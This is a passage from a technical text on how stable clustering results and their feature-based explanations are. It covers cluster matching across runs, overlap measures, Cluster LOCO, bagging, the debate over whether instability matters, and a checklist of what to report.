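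The random seed can change a clustering method's accuracy a lot on one data set and not at all on another. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *scCluBench*, ran single-cell clustering methods five times on each of 36 data sets. Louvain, which clusters a graph of similar cells, averaged 73.5% accuracy on a set of pancreas cells, with a standard deviation of zero, and 70.5% on a set of blood cells, with a standard deviation of 18.3 points.

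Five runs are enough to reveal a variation of that size, but not to show that a conclusion nearly always holds. A conclusion that holds in all five of five independent runs could plausibly hold in as few as 55% of runs overall. If it holds in 100 out of 100, that lower limit rises to 97%.

### Matching clusters across runs

The ARI doesn't depend on how each run numbers its clusters, but to compare a particular cluster's explanations across runs, an analyst has to know which clusters correspond. Analysts usually match them by optimal assignment, which means counting how many points each cluster in one run shares with each cluster in the other, then choosing the one-to-one matching with the highest total. With 25 clusters in each run there are about 10²⁵ possible matchings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one quickly.

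Here is an example with 150 points:

| | Run 2, cluster 1 | Run 2, cluster 2 | Run 2, cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, cluster A | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| Run 1, cluster B | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Run 1, cluster C | 0 | 5 | 30 |

Pairing A with 1 first, because they share the most points (40), leaves B with a poor match. The highest total then possible is 70, with B paired with 2 and C with 3. Optimal assignment pairs A with 2, B with 1 and C with 3, for a total of 103. The other 47 of the 150 points, or 31%, changed cluster. Von Luxburg calls this share the minimal matching distance.

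Paired clusters can still differ a lot. B and 1 share 38 of the 80 distinct points they contain together, so their Jaccard index is 0.48. The index is 0.44 for A and 2, and 0.81 for C and 3. If a match requires an index of at least, say, 0.5, only C has one. Cluster A has split, and half of it has merged with B. Comparing the explanations of A and 2 as if they described the same cluster would be misleading.

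If the two runs use different points, the analyst first has to extend each clustering to the other run's points, by assigning each point to its nearest centre for k-means or by training a classifier for other algorithms. Von Luxburg warns that it is unclear what bias the classifier introduces.

Splits are common when the number of clusters varies. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, the DESC method formed 12 clusters from muscle cells of 6 types, and 2 clusters from ear cells of 5 types. Matching clusters to cell types one-to-one leaves at least six of the 12 muscle clusters unmatched. A split is easier to recognise from the share of each small cluster that lies inside the large one. If a cluster of 100 points splits cleanly into 60 and 40, the Jaccard indices with the original cluster are 0.6 and 0.4, but both shares are 100%. The analyst can then join the two parts, explain them together and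 compare that explanation with the original cluster's, while still reporting the split.

When a cluster is missing from some runs, those runs have no explanation of it to compare, and leaving them out would make its explanation look more stable than it is. If a cluster appears in 40 of 100 runs and has the same top feature in all 40, both numbers belong in the report. Alternatively, the analyst can look for points that stay together even when the clusters around them change. *Clustering with Confidence* (2016) introduces a method for finding such "core clusters" by clustering resampled versions of the data. The analyst can then explain only the core clusters, without forcing a match for the points outside them.

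Xu and colleagues also match clusters to cell types by their marker genes. They list the 100 most distinctive genes for each cluster and each known type, then assign each cluster the type whose list shares the most genes with its own. Several clusters can receive the same type, so the method works even when a type is split across clusters. But an analyst testing whether explanations are stable should match clusters by shared points instead, because matching by explanation selects the pairs whose explanations agree.

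### Agreement on clusters, features and conclusions

Suppose the bank's analyst has 200 applications, and two runs each divide them into two clusters of 100. After matching, 15 applications from each cluster switch to the other. The runs agree on 85% of the applications, but the ARI is 0.49, which is only moderate agreement.

The five most important features in the first run are debt, income, age, savings and rent. In the second run, length of employment replaces rent. The two lists share four of six distinct features, so their Jaccard overlap is 4/6, or about 0.67.

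This overlap is more impressive when there are more features to choose from. If two runs each picked five out of ten features at random, they would share at least four about 10% of the time. With 100 features, this would happen about once in 160,000 tries.

The Jaccard overlap also doesn't account for the order of features. Average overlap does, by computing the share of common features in the top one, the top two and so on, and averaging these shares. If both runs rank the four common features in the same order and put the differing one last, the average overlap is 0.96. If the second run puts length of employment first, followed by the common features in reverse order, the average overlap is 0.38, but the Jaccard overlap is still 0.67. Neither measure shows whether a feature's values differ in the same direction in both runs. For example, debt could be high in a cluster in one run and low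 in the matching cluster in the other.

The analyst may conclude that debt, income, age and savings were among the top five features in both runs, and that they matter more consistently than rent. The two runs don't justify telling any of the 30 applicants who switched clusters which group they belong to, nor do they show that there are two separate groups. If applicants vary gradually from low to high debt, two runs that divide this range at slightly different points will produce different clusters but similar top features. To support the conclusion about debt, the analyst needs to count how often it is among the top five features over many more runs.

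Clusters can also be more stable than their explanations. If two features carry nearly the same information, an explanation may use one in the first run and the other in the second, even though the clusters are identical.

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, measured the stability of clusterings and feature rankings on tabular datasets from many fields, with 100 repeats. They compared clusterings with the ARI and other indices, and rankings with measures such as the Jaccard index and average overlap. The rankings came from models trained to predict a label, not from explanations of clusters. The rankings were generally unstable and the clusterings much more stable, though scores from different indices are only roughly comparable.

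Most pairs of clustering algorithms had an ARI of about 0.5 on the same data. Even k-means and k-means++, which differ only in their starting centres, reached 0.81. Single linkage was the least consistent algorithm, but no algorithm was the most stable on every data set.

The results also depended on how stability was measured. When Gan and colleagues reduced the data with an autoencoder before clustering, the clusters were less consistent than with any other reduction method, but each point's nearest neighbours were the most consistent. An explanation based on a point's neighbours could therefore be stable even when one based on its cluster is not.

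Gan and colleagues found that in most data sets, a method's accuracy was not significantly related to the stability of its feature ranking. Completeness is also a kind of predictive accuracy, so high completeness does not remove the need to rerun the explanation to test its stability.

### Cluster LOCO

He and Allen's method for finding out which features drive a clustering, outlined earlier, is called Cluster LOCO (leave one covariate out). The basic version has five steps:

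1. Split the data into two halves and cluster each one separately with the same algorithm.
2. Train a classifier on the first half to predict its cluster labels from all the features.
3. Apply the classifier to the second half and measure how well its predictions agree with the clusters found there.
4. Remove feature j from both halves, train a new classifier on the same labels, and measure the agreement again.
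5. Take the loss of agreement as the importance of feature j.

If z stands for the clusters found in the second half, X for its data, f for the classifier with all features and f₋ⱼ for the one without feature j, the score is

Δⱼ = Error(z, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ)) − Error(z, f(X)).

He and Allen usually take the negative ARI as the error, so the importance of feature j is the ARI with all features minus the ARI without feature j. If the ARI falls from 0.90 to 0.50, the importance is 0.40.

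The basic version doesn't cluster the data again after removing a feature, so a low score means only that a classifier can recover the clusters without that feature. The clustering algorithm might not have found them without it.

The ensemble version, Cluster LOCO-MP, draws thousands of "minipatches", small random subsets of points and features. It clusters each minipatch, matches the labels to a reference clustering by optimal assignment, and gives each point the label it receives most often. It also trains a classifier on every minipatch. To score feature j, it predicts each point's label twice, using only classifiers trained without that point. The first prediction uses all of these classifiers, and the second uses only those also trained without feature j. The score is the increase in error from the first prediction to the second.

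If each of 5,000 minipatches contains 20% of the points and 20% of the features, about 4,000 leave out any given point, and about 3,200 of those also leave out feature j. The clusters in these 3,200 minipatches are formed without feature j, unlike in the basic version. Many of these minipatches also lack features correlated with j, so two similar features are less likely to hide each other's importance.

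He and Allen first tested the basic version on three interlaced, curved clusters, with three informative features and two noise features. Spectral clustering recovered the groups perfectly (an ARI of 1), while k-means reached 0.40. Cluster LOCO, applied to the spectral clusters, was the only score they tested that separated the informative features from the noise and ranked them correctly. The methods that explained k-means gave noise features high importance, but they may have explained the k-means clusters correctly, so the result partly compares clustering algorithms.

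The larger simulations had 3,500 points in seven clusters, with ten informative features and between 10 and 990 noise features. He and Allen counted how many of the ten informative features appeared in each method's top ten, averaged over 100 simulated data sets. On normally distributed clusters, the ensemble version found all ten when there were up to 500 features in total, and slightly fewer than ten when there were 1,000. Two methods built for k-means also did well there. On skewed or curved clusters, the ensemble version usually did better than the alternatives, but it had an advantage because it explained the algorithm that suited each simulation best, while the k-means methods were limited to k-means.

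He and Allen also tried it on 700 blood cells of ten known types, with 765 genes. They took the ten top genes for each type and counted how many were known markers of that type or of another one. Adding up their counts for the ten types gives these totals out of 100:

| Method and clustering | Markers of the right type | Markers of other types |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster LOCO-MP, Ward's linkage | 27 | 22 |
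| Layer-wise relevance propagation, k-means | 16 | 21 |
| Standard gene tests, Louvain | 21 | 32 |

Cluster LOCO-MP found the most correct markers overall, but for dendritic cells it found five and the standard tests found eight. These results compare whole pipelines, so some of the difference may come from the clusters.

The matching may also have distorted the table. Louvain formed 11 clusters for the ten types, and three of them had very similar top genes. According to He and Allen, Louvain had divided the dendritic cells too finely. One-to-one matching could label only one of the three as dendritic, so it labelled another as a kind of T cell and left the third unmatched. Nine of the ten top genes in the cluster labelled as T cells then counted as markers of other types, although they may have been correct for the cells it contained. Without that T-cell type, the last column would read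 19, 21 and 23, and most of the gap would disappear.

Cluster LOCO scores are specific to the chosen algorithm and settings. Suppose points are spread evenly along feature 1 and hardly vary in feature 2. K-means with k = 2 splits each half of the data near the middle of feature 1, so the classifier's predictions agree almost perfectly with the new clusters. Without feature 1, the agreement falls to about zero. Feature 1 therefore gets a score close to 1, which correctly explains what k-means did, even though the data contain no groups. He and Allen therefore advise analysts to choose and validate the clustering before using the scores. To test whether a feature matters beyond one algorithm, an analyst can repeat the scoring for every algorithm in the range.

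### The bagging approach

*Explainable cluster analysis* (Quetti, Ballante and colleagues, 2026) builds both a clustering and its explanation by bagging, which combines results from resampled versions of the data. Each of 100 runs resamples the data and applies k-means to m randomly chosen features. It then assigns every original point to the nearest centre and computes the mutual information between each chosen feature and the cluster labels, which measures how much knowing a point's cluster reduces uncertainty about the feature.

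The importance of feature j is a weighted average over the runs that included it:

FIⱼ = Σ w_b I_bj / Σ w_b.

I_bj is the mutual information in run b, scaled to between 0 and 1. The weight w_b is the Dunn index, which is the smallest distance between points in different clusters divided by the largest distance within a cluster. Runs with compact, well-separated clusters therefore count more.

For the final clustering, Quetti and colleagues choose the run closest to all the others, again weighted by the Dunn index. They measure distance by the variation of information, H(a) + H(b) − 2I(a, b), where H is the entropy of a clustering and I is the mutual information between two clusterings. This distance is zero for identical clusterings and doesn't depend on label names, so the method doesn't require matching clusters across runs.

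They tested it on artificial data with three clusters, three informative features and three noise features, and gave it the correct k. Ordinary k-means had an ARI of 0.55 with the true groups. The results for their method depended heavily on m:

| Features per run (m) | No resampling | Ordinary bootstrap | Bayesian bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
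| 5 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

(The ordinary bootstrap samples points with replacement. The Bayesian version also draws on a prior distribution.)

The feature scores were much steadier. With five features per run, the informative features scored about 1.00, 0.92 and 0.71, and the noise features scored about 0.12, with standard deviations of at most 0.05. The explanation identified the informative features even though the clusters matched the true groups only moderately. Quetti and colleagues describe their method as robust to the choice of m, which is true of the feature scores but not of the clusters. An analyst without the true labels couldn't have known that three features per run was best.

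Bagging and Cluster LOCO can rank the same features differently because they measure different things. If a data set contains two copies of an important feature, both copies score high under bagging because each has high mutual information with the clusters, but both score close to zero under the basic version of Cluster LOCO. Bagging therefore suits an analyst who wants to describe the clusters, while Cluster LOCO suits one who wants to know which features are indispensable.

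Neither an average score nor a final clustering shows how much the runs disagreed. Bagging returns a single clustering even if half the runs split the data by age and half by income. Analysts who use bagging should also report the agreement between the individual runs. They should calculate it without the Dunn weights, which would make runs with poorly separated clusters count less.

### Is instability a defect?

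Gan and colleagues consider an explanation too untrustworthy for scientific discovery if it changes substantially after a small change to the data. *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025), which studies the clustering of short texts, makes the weaker claim that stability is a precursor to meaningful clusters but does not guarantee them.

*Clustering* (von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon, 2012) argues instead that nobody can judge a clustering without knowing what it is for. A shop might group customers by what they buy to arrange its shelves, but use the times they shop to schedule staff. Both clusterings could be right even if the ARI between them is near zero. On this view, disagreement between algorithms may only mean that they serve different purposes.

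These views conflict less when the analyst separates variation due to the random seed from variation due to the algorithm or representation. Once the purpose, algorithm and settings are fixed, the analyst has no reason to prefer one seed to another, so a conclusion that changes with the seed is unreliable. Different algorithms or representations, however, can be suited to different questions. The analyst still has to state the purpose in advance, because otherwise they could defend any clustering by finding a purpose for it afterwards.

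Sometimes changing only the seed produces two different but reasonable clusterings. Von Luxburg gives the example of four groups arranged in a square. With k = 2, an algorithm may separate top from bottom in one run and left from right in the next. If each split occurs half the time, pairs of runs have an ARI of either 1 or about 0, and the average is about 0.5. The ARI was also about 0.5 in the bank example, but there the boundary moved only slightly between runs. A histogram of the pairwise ARIs can distinguish these cases, but the average can't. If the runs produce two distinct clusterings, the analyst can explain both instead of blending them.

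As with the choice of k, stability does not show that a clustering is right. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) proved in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* that, for large samples, a clustering is stable, even if k is wrong, when the algorithm's objective has a single best solution, and unstable when several solutions tie for best. Ties usually come from symmetry in the data, which may have nothing to do with the number of groups. For instance, if three equal groups form an equilateral triangle and k is 2, there are three equally good ways to merge two of them, so two large samples lead to different clusterings two times out of three. Moving one group farther away breaks the tie and gives the stable but wrong merger described earlier.

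The proof assumes an algorithm that always finds the best solution, which real k-means does not, so von Luxburg considers the pessimistic conclusion largely an artefact of this assumption. When k-means looks for three clusters in data with two well-separated groups, some starting procedures lead it to split one group in about half of the runs and the other group in the rest. This instability is a useful warning that k is too large. Keeping the best of many starts can remove the warning, because it brings k-means closer to the ideal algorithm. For example, if one group is wider, the best solution will usually be the one that splits it, and repeated runs will then give the same split. Analysts should therefore look at the results of individual starts as well as the best one.

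Stability also depends on sample size. When there is a single best solution, the share of points that change cluster between samples is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, whether or not the clusters are real. If 10% change with 1,000 points, about 1% will change with 100,000. A high stability score from millions of activations is therefore weak evidence of separate groups.

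Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that the share of data near the cluster boundaries limits how unstable a clustering can be. When there is a single best solution, high instability therefore suggests that the boundaries run through dense regions instead of gaps. Stability is less informative, since they also give examples of stable clusterings whose boundaries cut through dense data.

Xu and colleagues' results include a likely case of stable but poor clusters. On a set of kidney cells, the method scDSC had an accuracy of 40.1% with a standard deviation of zero over five runs. Another method, scMAE, varied by 3.5 points but averaged 84.0%, so an analyst who chose by stability alone would have picked the less accurate method.

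### What to report

A report on a cluster-based explanation should state:

- the question, and the conclusion that each run could confirm or contradict;
- the algorithms, settings and representations in the range, and whether the analyst fixed them in advance;
- the number of seeds and resamples, and how much each resample differed from the original data;
- how the analyst matched clusters, and how often each explained cluster split, merged or vanished;
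- the agreement between clusterings, with its spread as well as its average;
- the agreement between explanations, with the total number of features;
- the share of runs in which the conclusion held, separately for seeds, resamples and settings;
- any evidence from outside the clustering that the groups are real or useful for the stated purpose.
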